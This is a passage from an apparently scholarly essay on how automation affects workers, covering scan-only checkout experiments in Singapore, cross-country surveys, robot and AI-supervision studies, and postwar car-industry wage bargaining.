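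But the two kinds of evidence could conflict even for a single shop. Tills record completed sales and who made them, so they miss the work of an attendant who clears six false alarms, calms an angry customer and goes after someone who has left without paying. Even at the staffed till, the number of customers is a poor guide to the amount of work if each one brings more shopping. In the Korean stores, the value of the goods each cashier handled fell by perhaps 3 to 6 per cent, much less than the number of transactions. Daily totals also hide the rushes, which are what people mostly complained about.

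Interviews tend to overstate the effects of self-checkout on cashiers. Cashiers are more likely to describe a customer who swore at them than two quiet hours. People who agree to talk about self-checkout for half an hour, for a $50 gift card, have probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues. An interviewee can also say that the job feels busier without knowing whether the machines caused it or the shop had failed to replace someone who left.

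ECR Retail Loss advised retailers in 2022 to start measuring how often self-checkout alerts occur, how long customers wait for help, and how many incidents of abuse staff experience. Comparing these figures with the staff rota would show how much an attendant does in an hour when the till records no sales.

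## Experiments with scan-only checkouts in Singapore

At a scan-only checkout, the cashier still handles every basket and the machine takes only the payment, so till records capture more of the work than they do at a self-checkout. The cashier also serves one customer at a time, whereas the self-checkout attendants Moradi and colleagues interviewed dealt with several at once. Scan-only checkouts are therefore a good place to study how automating one task affects the rest of a job. Economists in Singapore have studied them using till logs, heart-rate monitors and questions about pay.

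### How taking payment can slow down scanning

Even if people work faster when they specialise, many jobs still combine several tasks. Gong and Png begin with an explanation from the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued that two people who share a job have to coordinate. Two people at one till would spend part of the day waiting for each other, and supermarkets seldom staff tills that way. Gong and Png argue that coordinating with a machine takes much less effort.

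In their model, a cashier puts effort e₁ into scanning and e₂ into taking payment, and both tire her and use up her concentration. The important question is whether working harder at one task makes extra effort at the other more tiring, which economists call increasing differences in the cost of effort. This could happen because starting each new task takes mental effort, or because both tasks draw on the same limited concentration.

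A simple cost function with this property is

C = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + b·e₁·e₂

where b measures how much the tasks interfere with each other. One more unit of scanning effort then costs the cashier e₁ + b·e₂. Suppose that it is worth v to her, perhaps because hard work makes her job safer. She speeds up until the cost equals v, so e₁ = v − b·e₂. With v = 10, e₂ = 4 and b = ¼, she puts 9 units of effort into scanning. When a machine takes the payments, e₂ falls to zero and she puts in 10, which is 11 per cent more. These numbers are only an illustration, but Gong and Png prove the result for any cost function with enough interference between the tasks.

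The cashiers who suffer most from the interference should speed up most. If the machine is cheap enough, it doesn't have to be better than a person at taking payments, because part of the gain comes from the cashier's faster scanning. But some people enjoy switching between tasks. For them b is negative, and they would scan more slowly without the payments.

### Rotating the cashiers

Four stores of a Singapore supermarket group temporarily had both conventional and scan-only counters. Their managers agreed to move cashiers between counters every day instead of every week for 38 days in December 2017 and May 2018, so Gong and Png could compare the same cashier at both types of counter. Nobody told the cashiers about the experiment. They would have noticed the more frequent moves and might have reacted to them, but leaving out the first day made no difference to the result.

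The tills recorded what was in each basket, and the counters' logs showed how long scanning and payment each took. Gong and Png measured speed as the number of items divided by the scanning time. Their main sample has 152,246 transactions handled by the 38 cashiers who worked at both kinds of counter.

On a simple average, cashiers were slower at the scan-only counters, processing 14.0 items a minute compared with 14.7 at the others. Gong and Png attribute this to a small number of extremely fast transactions. In logarithms, which give such extremes less weight, cashiers were 6 per cent faster at the scan-only counters. The stores also differed in layout, and one had its scan-only counters on an upper floor that attracted fewer customers. The table shows how the estimate changes as the comparison accounts for such differences.

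| Comparison allows for | Gain in scanning speed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the counter only | 6.0% | −10.9% to 23.9% |
| Also differences between stores | 14.1% | 5.9% to 22.1% |
| Differences between cashiers instead | 10.8% | 4.6% to 16.5% |
| Also the date and the hour | 10.0% | 4.3% to 15.1% |
| Cashiers, and each hour of the week | 10.9% | 4.7% to 16.6% |

Gong and Png prefer the last estimate, which has the strictest controls. It is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to exactly 11.5 per cent. The range is wide despite the many transactions because there were only 38 cashiers. Still, every estimate that compares cashiers with themselves is close to 10 or 11 per cent.

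The cashiers who were slowest at the conventional counters gained the most, as the model predicts. Some of this pattern could be chance, since a cashier who happened to have bad days at the conventional counter would look slow there and then seem to improve.

### From faster scanning to more customers

Gong and Png work out what the faster scanning would mean for a counter with a constant queue.

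| Counter | Scanning | Payment | Customers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 31.9 seconds | 7.6 seconds | 1.52 |
| Scan-only, at the old scanning speed | 31.9 seconds | none | 1.88 |
| Scan-only, at the new scanning speed | 28.4 seconds | none | 2.11 |

Of the 0.59 extra customers a minute, 0.36 come from dropping the payment and 0.23 from scanning faster. The 0.23 is slightly too high, because working 10.9 per cent faster cuts the time needed by only 9.8 per cent. The correct total is about 2.08 customers a minute. Even with this correction, faster scanning adds more than half as much as dropping the payment does.

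The example implies a rise of almost 40 per cent, but customers served per counter hour rose by only about 21 per cent. The main reason is probably that a real counter doesn't have a constant queue. Customers also need time to walk up and unload, and the logs did not time packing after the last item.

Over a whole shift the difference nearly disappears. The average cashier served 194 customers in 378 minutes on conventional days and 204 in 404 minutes on scan-only days. Both are about 30 customers an hour, though these raw averages mix the four stores. Managers opened and closed counters as customers came and went, and cashiers without a counter helped pack or stocked the shelves. Much of the time saved at the till during the trial therefore went into other work. The supermarket could save on wages only by employing fewer people or getting more done elsewhere in the shop.

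### Did slower customers avoid the new counters?

Cashiers rotated between the counters, but customers chose which counter to use. If slower customers preferred the conventional counters, cashiers there would appear slower than they were. The supermarket group withheld customer data for commercial reasons, so Gong and Png compared shopping baskets across the counters for signs that the customers differed.

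The baskets were similar in size, value and average price, and in the quantities of most kinds of goods. Allowing for what people bought and how they paid raised the estimated gain slightly, to between 11 and 12 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of counter was about the same on Wednesdays, when older customers get a discount, as on other days.

Some customers did choose by type of counter. Store managers reported that older people with a lot of coins preferred to use the kiosks, which count the coins, rather than bother a cashier. If anything, this should have made scan-only customers slower and hidden part of the gain. A bigger problem is that the same person may behave differently at the two counters. A customer who is about to pay the cashier might look for a purse during scanning, whereas one who will pay at a kiosk might help with the bags. Gong and Png concede that even data on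 customers could not rule this out.

They also checked for tiredness and for help with packing, which cashiers were more likely to get when other counters were closed. Neither check changed the estimate much. Practice doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since cashiers were not significantly faster on a second scan-only day in a row.

Gong and Png tested for interference between scanning and payment using only the conventional counters. Simply comparing the times for the two tasks would mislead, because cashiers may hurry both when the queue is long. They needed something that changed scanning speed without affecting payment, so they used packs of vegetables, which have a barcode in a uniform, easy position. Cashiers scanned faster when baskets held more vegetables. For every 1 per cent increase in scanning speed, they took 0.66 per cent longer over payment, though the data were compatible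 with anything from 0.07 to 1.2 per cent.

This is weaker evidence than the rotation. An easy barcode lets a cashier go faster without trying harder, so it may not tire her before she takes the payment. People who buy a lot of vegetables may also pay differently from other customers. The evidence that cashiers scanned faster is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they did.

### What cashiers would give up to avoid payments

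Cashiers could scan faster and still dislike the new job. *Cost of Cash* (Png and Tan, 2020) reports an experiment to measure how much supermarket cashiers minded taking payment, in which they chose between handling cards and handling cash at different rates of pay. According to NUS Business School's *Cashiers need to be compensated with wage premium to handle cash payments* (2021), 112 cashiers from 15 outlets took part. At equal pay, 79 per cent preferred cards, 5 per cent preferred cash and 16 per cent didn't mind. Among those who preferred cards, the median cashier wanted S$37.50 more a month to handle cash, or 1.8 per cent of a typical wage of S$2,100. This compensating differential is small, at about S$1.50 per working day.

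Gong and Png found that cashiers took cash payments more quickly than card payments, so speed can't be why they preferred cards. The preference probably has more to do with the risk of a mistake. Png told the business school that supermarkets often ask cashiers to cover till shortfalls out of their own pockets. An employer could drop that rule without buying any machines, and cashiers would presumably mind cash less.

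In *The Cost of Stress*, Png and Tan (2019) also report a laboratory experiment, which they registered before it began. For 15 minutes, 122 vocational students earned a small sum for each correct transaction while a device on the chest recorded the intervals between heartbeats. Some were randomly assigned to take 70 per cent of payments in cash, and the others 70 per cent by card. Among students who took mostly cash, the highest earners showed more stress than the lowest earners, but there was no such difference among those who took mostly cards. The result supports the idea that doing well with cash is stressful, but the comparison is between high and low earners, not directly between handling cash and handling cards.

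The evidence on the scan-only job itself comes from Pinchuan Ong and Ivan Png, whose paper has changed a good deal between versions. *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply* (2019, revised until 2022) valued the new job at 4.1 per cent of wages. Their latest paper on cashiers, *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers*, gives a range instead.

| Version | Value of the scan-only job to cashiers | Other result |
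|---|---|---|
| Draft of 2021, as Gong and Png cite it | median of 3.7% of monthly wages | 83% preferred the scan-only job |
| Version revised in 2022 | 4.1% of wages | labour supply up 11% |
| Latest version on cashiers | 1.5% to 7.3% of wages | heart rate down 3.5% |

The latest range is the one to use. On a wage of S$2,100, it is S$32 to S$153 a month. It contains both earlier figures, so the versions are consistent.

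Ong and Png obtained these values from vignette experiments, in which people choose between imaginary job offers. As the lecture slides *Automation* outline the question, a cashier chooses between a conventional counter at her present pay and a scan-only counter at different pay. By varying the difference in pay, researchers can find the point at which she switches. But no cashier gave up any money, and people may be more willing to give up imaginary wages than real ones.

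The supermarket group converted its stores one after another, so Ong and Png could compare cashiers in converted stores with those in stores not yet converted. Cashiers in converted stores preferred the new job more strongly, perhaps because people like it better once they have tried it. But they were also more averse to risk, which working at a different till is unlikely to have caused. People who worry about mistakes with money were probably more willing to join or stay after the conversion, and this selection effect may explain part of the stronger preference.

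The 11 per cent rise in labour supply, meaning the amount of work people are willing to do, deserves less weight than the other figures because the latest version's summary no longer includes it. If a more pleasant job attracts people as much as a raise of the same value, the rise implies that an improvement worth 1 per cent of wages brought in nearly 3 per cent more labour. That is not implausible for one supermarket group, which could draw staff from other shops, but a city's supermarkets could not all do so at once.

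Png and Tan's results also cast doubt on the group's plan to attract more Singaporeans with scan-only work. They found that local cashiers wanted less extra pay for handling cash than foreign cashiers did, so not having to handle cash was probably worth less to the people the company was trying to recruit.

The fall in heart rate is small, less than three beats a minute for someone whose heart beats 80 times a minute. It suggests a less stressful job, because faster scanning should, if anything, raise the heart rate. But as with the slat sorters' adrenaline, the fall could also reflect less interest in the work.

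### Why a narrower job could feel better

Ong and Png, who call the change "technological deskilling", explain the cashiers' preference by task-skill fit, the match between what a job demands and what the worker can do. People tend to find work motivating and absorbing when they feel able to do it. Cashiers who find mental arithmetic hard, with a queue watching and their own money at stake, would be most relieved to stop doing it. For those who find it easy, the job could become dull.

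Their research on ride-hail drivers is a better test of this idea, because it compares more and less skilled people. *Deskilling technology affords work amenity, increases labor supply* (Ong and Png, 2025), the journal article from the project, is about drivers who use map apps, which find the route for them. In a vignette experiment, the app made drivers who knew the city poorly 8 per cent more likely to work, and those who knew it well 4 per cent more likely.

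Ong and Png then randomly assigned 50 drivers to make a journey with or without a map app while wearing a heart monitor. Drivers with the app had lower heart rates and reported less anxiety, according to the Strategic Management Society's *Deskilling tech levels the job market for ride-hail drivers*. One driver told the researchers that without the app "I simply could not do the job".

The cashier evidence fits the theory less well. In Png and Tan's laboratory, the students who earned most were better at arithmetic, but they also showed more stress when handling cash, perhaps because they were trying harder. Being good at the task did not make it relaxing, so the fit between skills and tasks can't be the whole explanation.

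A simpler explanation is that most cashiers had never much liked handling payment. A cashier may want more interesting work, as many assemblers did, but counting change may not be the kind she wants. Payment also gave customers a chance to talk to the cashier, and the cashiers at BigGrocery who took pride in knowing their customers might have missed that more than they expected.

### What the trials could not measure

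During the experiment, cashiers switched between the two kinds of counter every day, so they still took payments on some days. Afterwards the group converted all its stores, and cashiers at the tills only scanned and packed. The experiment therefore measured scan-only work only when cashiers alternated it with ordinary checkout work. Boredom takes time to build up, and the daily rotation may have held it off, as changing stations seemed to do for relief men on car assembly lines.

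Comparing converted with unconverted stores partly solves this problem, because some cashiers had presumably worked in the converted stores for longer. But cashiers who found the new job unbearable could have quit or moved to another supermarket before Ong and Png asked about it.

Taking payment also gave cashiers' arms a break from lifting and scanning. On the average day with conventional checkouts in Gong and Png's data, a cashier took payment from 194 customers at 7.6 seconds each, or about 25 minutes in short breaks spread over the shift. Supermarket cashiers have more hand and shoulder disorders than other supermarket staff, and faster scanning with fewer breaks could add to these disorders. They usually develop over months or years, so 38 days is too short to show much effect. Helping to pack and stocking shelves may restore some of the lost variety, though packing also works the arms.

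The faster pace might become a burden if supervisors impose it. A cashier who chooses her own speed can't lose from a fall in the cost of effort, because she could go on scanning as before. In the example above, her total cost of effort falls from 57.5 to 50 even though she raises her scanning effort from 9 to 10. But if a supervisor noticed that she had become faster and insisted on 11, her cost would rise to 60.5, and she would be worse off than when she took payments.

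Gong and Png found no sign that supervisors had set a target time for each customer, but they report that supervisors watched the cashiers closely. A company that knows how fast its cashiers can scan may come to expect that speed, as Ford did with faster methods.

### Who gained when pay stayed fixed

The cashiers earned a monthly wage and a substantial annual bonus that depended on the group's profit. A cashier who scanned 11 per cent faster therefore earned nothing extra directly. According to the stores' managers, cashiers worked hard because of the bonus and because they wanted to keep their jobs. But one cashier's scanning hardly affects the profit of 44 stores, so wanting to keep the job was probably the stronger motive.

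Before the conversion, the company employed 471 full-time cashiers, whose wages came to S$11.79 million a year. Gong and Png estimate that it would save S$2.48 million a year if it needed 21 per cent fewer of them. The kiosks would cost S$7.72 million, plus S$0.68 million a year for the floor space, so they would pay for themselves in about 4.3 years.

The estimated saving is somewhat too high, because cashiers who serve 21 per cent more customers an hour need 17 per cent fewer hours to serve the same number. The corrected saving is S$2.05 million a year, which gives a payback time of 5.7 years. The calculation also assumes that the company employs about 80 fewer cashiers. In a labour shortage this might mean leaving vacancies unfilled or renewing fewer foreign workers' permits, and the foreign workers who lost their jobs would not benefit from the more pleasant work.

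The same figures allow a rough comparison with the cashiers' gain. The remaining cashiers would earn S$9.7 million a year in total, and 1.5 to 7.3 per cent of that is S$0.15 million to S$0.7 million. The company would save about S$1.4 million a year after paying for the floor space, or S$0.6 million if the kiosks lasted ten years and cost nothing to maintain. So the cashiers who stayed may have gained about as much as the company did, though their gain was a more pleasant job rather than money.

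Customers took on the payment work unpaid. Some liked the kiosks, including people with pockets full of coins, and shorter queues would have benefited everyone. But Gong and Png timed only the cashiers, and they acknowledge that handling the payment may also require some mental effort from customers. If a customer takes longer at the kiosk than the 7.6 seconds a cashier needed, part of the measured productivity gain is work shifted to customers, whose time doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

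The cashiers' share could also shrink over time. Png told NUS Business School that people will accept lower wages for less stressful work, and that employers who redesign jobs to be less stressful save directly on labour costs. A cashier already in the job clearly gains from a more pleasant till at the same wage. But if the company then raises wages more slowly because recruiting is easier, someone who joins a few years later could get the more pleasant job at lower pay than she would otherwise have received, and be no better off overall than a cashier who took the payments herself.

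## Surveys across countries and occupations

Gong and Png's estimate of faster scanning is based on 38 cashiers in one supermarket group. Large surveys can show whether effects on workers are common, but the researchers seldom know whether a machine has arrived in a particular person's job. They rely instead on an estimate of how easily machines could do the work, the number of robots in the industry, or the worker's own opinion.

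### Jobs that machines could do

Nazareno and Schiff (2021), in *The impact of automation and artificial intelligence on worker well-being*, studied how the spread of automation affects people who keep their jobs. They used data on 5,718 American workers from five rounds of the General Social Survey, a national survey, between 2002 and 2018. They began with five hypotheses, which predict different combinations of effects.

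| Hypothesis | Stress | Satisfaction and health |
|---|---|---|
| Creative freedom: machines take the dull tasks | falls | rise |
| Cognitive overload: only the demanding tasks remain | rises | fall |
| Loss of meaning: machines take the tasks people valued | falls | fall |
| Surveillance and control: machines watch and direct workers | rises | fall |
| Insecurity: workers fear for their jobs | rises | fall |

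To measure automation, they gave each worker a score that two other researchers, Frey and Osborne, had estimated for the worker's occupation. The score is the probability, judged from the tasks involved, that computers could take over the occupation within a decade or two. The next table compares workers whose scores differ by one standard deviation, or 37 percentage points. Differences in outcomes are also given in standard deviations.

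| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted for worker and industry | Also adjusted for features of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Stress | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| Health | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

Workers in high-scoring occupations were less satisfied, less stressed and in worse health. This pattern fits the loss-of-meaning hypothesis best. The differences are small, and the score alone accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

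When Nazareno and Schiff adjusted for the workers' lower autonomy alone, the gap in satisfaction almost vanished. One would expect that result if machines had made jobs less satisfying by reducing autonomy, but also if no machine had arrived, because jobs that already leave little to the worker's judgement are the easiest to automate. Many of these workers may never have had the meaning that, according to the hypothesis, they lost.

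The health gap has a similar problem. Nazareno and Schiff calculated that an unmeasured factor could account for the whole gap if it was linked to both a high score and poor health by a ratio of about 1.6. Low income might well be linked that strongly to both, and it is not among the controls they list.

In these data, autonomy was associated with more satisfaction and better health, but also with more stress, which fits poorly with Karasek's model. However, the survey asked only how often people found their work stressful, while Karasek measured exhaustion and depression. A manager with interesting problems may often find work stressful without being exhausted or depressed.

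Nazareno and Schiff found little support for the insecurity hypothesis. After they accounted for the features of the job, workers with high automation scores felt no less secure than others. They also looked at workers whom Frey and Osborne considered at high risk but an older classification, based on routine tasks, did not. These workers had reason to fear future automation and had probably experienced little of it so far, but they were no worse off than workers whom both measures rated low-risk, perhaps because they had never heard of the forecast. An earlier study by Patel and colleagues had blamed insecurity for the worse health of American counties with high automation scores, but county averages include people who have already lost their jobs.

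Whether more automatable jobs are less satisfying depends on which technology the automation scores measure. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted job satisfaction and meaning for 417 occupations against Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation scores, and the most automatable jobs came out worst. They then kept the same survey answers but replaced the scores with 2023 estimates of how far language models could help with each occupation's tasks. The relationship weakened or even reversed, because teachers, therapists and senior executives now had high scores.

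Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found something similar for individual tasks. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks they knew well from their own jobs. The workers gave higher ratings for creativity, happiness and freedom to the tasks that AI was more likely to take over or speed up, and higher ratings for personal contact and relationships to the less exposed tasks. The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks by using language models to predict what workers would say.

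These ratings suggest that the scan-only checkout, where the machine took over a task most cashiers disliked, may be a poor guide to what will happen in offices. They don't show that AI will make jobs worse, because people can enjoy a task and still be glad of help with it.

### Robots in industry

Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, combined records of robots installed in 14 industries across 20 European countries with 2010, 2015 and 2021 surveys of workers' autonomy and the meaningfulness of their work.

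An industry in trouble might buy few robots and also treat its workers badly, which would distort a simple comparison of industries with many and few robots. Nikolova and colleagues therefore predicted the growth in robots in each country's industries from the growth in the same industries in other countries. A Spanish car maker's local difficulties can hardly affect how many robots German or Polish car makers buy. This method doesn't correct for the possibility that people who care about autonomy avoid industries with many robots.

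Where the four-year increase in robots per worker was twice as large, workers rated the meaningfulness of their work 0.9 per cent lower and their autonomy 1 per cent lower. Each difference is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The effect on workers' sense of competence was also negative but less certain, and the effect on their relationships at work was smaller still.

Nikolova and colleagues also estimate that if the food industry had as many robots per worker as the car industry, meaningfulness would fall by 6.8 per cent and autonomy by 7.5 per cent. But they obtained these figures by multiplying the effect of one doubling by 7.5, although each doubling has the same effect in their model. The increase in their example, from 74 to 629 robots per 10,000 workers, is just over three doublings, which would lower meaningfulness and autonomy by about 3 per cent each. Even that is rough,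 because the model is based on increases in robots and the example uses totals.

The effects varied widely between workers. Only people with repetitive tasks lost autonomy, and working with a computer offset the loss. To illustrate how this can happen, Nikolova and colleagues cite a study by Barrett and colleagues of a hospital pharmacy that installed a drug-dispensing robot. The pharmacists got their medicines faster and had more time to talk to patients. The assistants, who used to know where everything was shelved, now loaded the machine and followed its directions. The technicians gained status because the robot often stopped and only they had permission to fix it.

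A survey that averaged these three groups might have found almost no effect. The European data average over much larger groups, since they assign the same figure to everyone in an industry, including the accounts department. The surveys also questioned different people each time. In 2021 interviewers worked by telephone because of the pandemic, and the share of graduates among respondents rose from roughly 30 to 54 per cent.

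The evidence on physical health is better. Nikolova and colleagues list several studies of robots and health, which generally find less physical strain and fewer injuries where factories install robots. The industrial robots in these studies mostly lift, weld and move things, unlike the warehouse robots that bring a picker more shelves per hour. An area's injury rate can also fall because robots have eliminated the most dangerous jobs, even if the remaining jobs are no safer.

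The evidence on mental health is more disputed. In American areas with more robots, Gihleb and colleagues found fewer workplace injuries but worse mental health and more deaths from drugs and alcohol. These results are compatible because the injury records cover people at work, while the health statistics cover everyone in the area, including those who lost their jobs.

In Germany, Gihleb and colleagues found that robots made work less physically demanding but found no effect on mental health. Abeliansky and Beulmann found in the same national household survey that mental health got worse, mainly among men and people in routine jobs who feared losing them. The first team measured workers' exposure to robots by their original occupation and the second by their industry. If the result depends on that choice, the effect is probably not large.

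In Norway, Schwabe and Castellacci found that robots in the local area made workers more afraid that a machine would replace them, and that this fear lowered their job satisfaction. About 40 per cent of their sample had this fear. The finding seems to contradict Nazareno and Schiff's, but the Norwegian question was about replacement by machines, whereas the American one was about job security in general. A worker may fear being replaced in ten years and still call the job secure today.

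### What workers expect of automation

Workers are more cheerful when researchers ask them directly. For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), Armstrong, Chen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran in nine countries in January 2024. They report a sample of more than 9,000 workers, though their country figures add up to 8,868. Amazon sponsored the survey, and the researchers state that they worked independently.

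The table gives the percentage of workers who expected automation and new technology to have a good effect minus the percentage who expected a bad one.

| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Autonomy | Learning and career | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 | 4 | 23 | 37 | 1 |
| France | 29 | 5 | 16 | 23 | 9 |
| Germany | 33 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 11 |
| Italy | 46 | 18 | 40 | 36 | 14 |
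| Japan | 34 | 7 | 16 | 25 | 2 |
| Poland | 48 | 17 | 25 | 43 | 49 |
| Spain | 37 | 13 | 30 | 37 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 29 | 3 | 19 | 34 | 1 |
| United States | 30 | −1 | 14 | 35 | −5 |

Only American workers gave negative answers overall, on pay and job security. Armstrong and colleagues had predicted that people would worry less about their jobs in countries with stronger social protection. The German, Italian and Spanish figures fit this prediction, but nine countries are too few to test it properly, and people in different countries use rating scales differently. The Polish figure for job security is so far from the others that it could be a mistake.

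A net score can also mislead. A score of 4 for pay could mean that 44 per cent were hopeful and 40 per cent worried, or that almost everybody expected no change.

The answers on autonomy are the hardest to reconcile with the other evidence, since European workers in industries with fast robot growth reported less autonomy. The two surveys differ partly because they reached different people. About four fifths of the workers in the MIT survey had office jobs, and for many of them automation presumably meant software they would operate themselves. That fits the European finding that people who worked with computers kept their autonomy.

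Workers who felt valued by their employer, trusted other people or liked their jobs were more optimistic about automation. Good employers may well introduce machines more considerately. But contented people also tend to answer most questions about work favourably, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

Armstrong and colleagues included an experiment in the questionnaire. They described an imaginary technology called Alpha to all the workers, then told a randomly chosen third that they would get a bonus if it raised their productivity, and another third that they could give input on how to use it. The promise of a bonus made people more positive, but the promise of input had no significant effect.

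This seems to be evidence against the idea that workers want a say, which the experience at NUMMI supports. But survey respondents can easily disbelieve a sentence about input in a questionnaire, whereas NUMMI's workers had seen managers accept their methods.

### AI supervision in an imaginary factory

Research on AI and well-being at work is still limited, and much of it describes older systems. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) summarises the main surveys. A German study covering 2000 to 2020 found that working with AI lowered job satisfaction by about 0.05 standard deviations and slightly improved satisfaction with health. A Finnish study found no large effects. Among nearly 5,000 British employees, those who used more AI software reported more autonomy and more meaningful work, but also more insecurity. The British result is a correlation, and employers may have given AI first to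 people with good jobs.

In Nikolova's own experiment, in October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker in a large factory and rated the job. They then read that the factory was introducing a system that would constantly watch for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of tiredness, and would advise workers what to do. The experiment randomly varied whether trained human supervisors, AI, or both together would do the watching, and participants then rated the job again.

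| Rating of the job, compared with human supervisors | AI alone | AI with human supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Value to society | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Fair wage | −0.02 (could be chance) | −0.04 (borderline) |

These figures are also in standard deviations, and the largest is about a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. Respondents thought that AI would protect the worker as well as people would, but would respect privacy and dignity less. Nikolova had expected human supervisors to soften the effect of AI, but they did not.

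The respondents judged how satisfied someone else would be in a hypothetical job. None of them worked under the system, fewer than half were employed, and their average age was about 55. The experiment is good evidence that the Dutch public thinks less of a factory job when AI monitors it, but weak evidence of how an assembler would feel after a month in such a job.

Nikolova expected a safety system to have little effect on ratings of the job's value to society, because it doesn't change what the factory makes. But those ratings were strongly correlated with ratings of meaningfulness (0.82), so people may have formed one general impression of the job and used it for every question.

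The study also compared two kinds of constant monitoring, with no factory where nobody watched the worker, so it can't show how much people minded the monitoring itself. The wage answers give no sign that people wanted higher pay to make up for AI supervision, but respondents chose from bands €500 wide, and many probably picked the same band twice.

### Why the methods disagree

Exposure studies score whole occupations, so they can miss the effect of a machine that only some workers in an occupation use. Suppose half the supermarkets in a city have installed scan-only checkouts. An exposure study gives every cashier in the city the same high score, whether or not her shop has the new machines. It then finds that cashiers have less autonomy than, say, nurses, but this was already true before the machines came.

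When the same cashier answers an opinion survey about automation in general, she may think of the kiosk beside her, of self-checkout machines that could replace her, or of something she saw on television. Her answer also depends on what she has learned to expect, as Kornhauser suspected of car workers. For that reason Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, argues that automation should be judged by the objective quality of the work and not by workers' preferences alone.

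Surveying the cashier before and after she gets a new till could show that she prefers it to the old one, as most of the Singapore cashiers did. Only this method, of the three, measures the change itself. But it misses cashiers who left before the second survey and can't show what happened at competing shops.

The European robot study falls between these types because it measures real changes in machinery but compares different workers each time. That helps explain why it found smaller effects than Parker did when she followed the same British factory workers through the introduction of an assembly line. The company she studied changed those workers' jobs directly, whereas most people in an industry that buys robots never work near one.

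### Can anyone measure a century?

The oldest data in these studies come from the 1990s. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider (2025), in *Meaningful Work in Historical Perspective*, notes that representative surveys of working conditions began only in the second half of the twentieth century and that few covered autonomy. Nobody can therefore compare the Ford workers of 1913 with today's workers on a single scale.

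Schneider suggests a substitute based on a psychological theory in which people find work meaningful when it gives them autonomy, competence (the sense of mastering a suitable challenge) and connection with others. Historians can use diaries or letters where these show how workers felt. Otherwise, they can check factory reports, trade handbooks and other records for whether workers could change the order, method or speed of their tasks, whether they solved unexpected problems themselves, and whether they could take a break when they chose.

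This works fairly well for comparing two jobs. A Ford fitter in 1908 could do most of these things, and a man on the chassis line in 1914 could do hardly any of them. It also gives Spencer the objective standard he wants, because a worker who has got used to the line's speed still can't change it.

To establish a trend, historians would also have to know how many people did each job, and the result would depend heavily on where they started. A series that begins with skilled fitters will show a long decline, but one that begins with hand spinners may not. Schneider notes that hand spinning and straw plaiting, common work for women before the factories, were repetitive too, though the worker could at least try to improve the quality of her work. Most people also combined several kinds of work instead of having a single occupation.

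Even at Ford, the figures for skill are hard to compare over time. Schneider cites estimates that 75 per cent of the company's jobs were skilled in 1910 and that 79 per cent took a week or less to learn in 1923. The first estimate is based on how jobs were classified, and the second on training time. The first is also higher than the two thirds in Ford's own ratings.

Many studies infer skill from job titles, using a ranking that stays the same in every period and country. They can't detect deskilling within an occupation, since a weaver counts as equally skilled before and after the power loom. Researchers could use software to search thousands of autobiographies and oral histories for how people described their work. Schneider warns that words change their meaning and topics go in and out of fashion, so more complaints about boredom might mean duller work or only a greater readiness to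 mention it.

Recent decades are easier to assess. Schneider cites a study by Soffia, Wood and colleagues which found that the share of European workers who considered their jobs meaningless fell between 2005 and 2015, while robots were spreading. The data are comparable over time but cover only ten years.

Economic historians have compiled wage records since the 1860s, but Schneider complains that most of them have treated pay as if it were all that workers wanted from a job.

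## Who received the gains after Ford

Wage records are more useful for tracing how companies, workers and customers divided the gains from automation than for measuring boredom. Ford introduced the five-dollar day on its own. After the car makers recognised the union, between 1937 and 1941, the companies and the union bargained over how to divide the gains.

### Car workers' pay after the war

Workers at General Motors struck for 113 days in the winter of 1945–46. Walter Reuther, who led the union's General Motors department, demanded a 30 per cent raise without an increase in car prices. The company refused to bargain over prices, and the workers went back for a raise of 18½ cents an hour, a little over half of what they had demanded. After that the union bargained mainly over the workers' share of the gains and let the company decide how much went to buyers.

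Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, then proposed a formula that would raise wages in line with consumer prices and add an "annual improvement factor". The company used it in a two-year contract in 1948 and a five-year contract in 1950. From 1950 the factor was 4 cents an hour each year, a little over 2 per cent of a car worker's pay, which roughly matched the country's long-run growth in output per hour. The company also agreed to pensions and paid half the cost of health insurance. *Fortune* magazine called the 1950 contract the Treaty of Detroit and thought General Motors had got a bargain, because it could now plan production for five years with little fear of a strike.

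This contract tied pay to productivity only loosely, because the raise was a fixed number of cents regardless of output at General Motors. If output per worker there grew faster than the national average, as it probably did while the industry was installing transfer machines, the company could keep the difference or pass it on to buyers. Management also kept control of methods and machinery, although Zupan had thought the work caused more discontent than wages.

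The economists Frank Levy and Peter Temin argue in *Inequality and Institutions in 20th Century America* (2007) that similar terms spread well beyond the car industry, with support from government policies such as the minimum wage. At the car makers the formula lasted about thirty years. By 1982 Ford and General Motors had lost a large part of their sales because of a recession and Japanese imports. The union gave up the annual improvement factor and accepted delays to its cost-of-living raises in return for some job protection and a share of profits. It still represented nearly all the companies' production workers, but the companies no longer had exceptional profits to share. In 2023, when the companies were profitable again, a six-week strike won a 25 per cent raise over four and a half years and brought back the cost-of-living payments the union had given up in 2009.

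### Displacement, productivity and "so-so" technology

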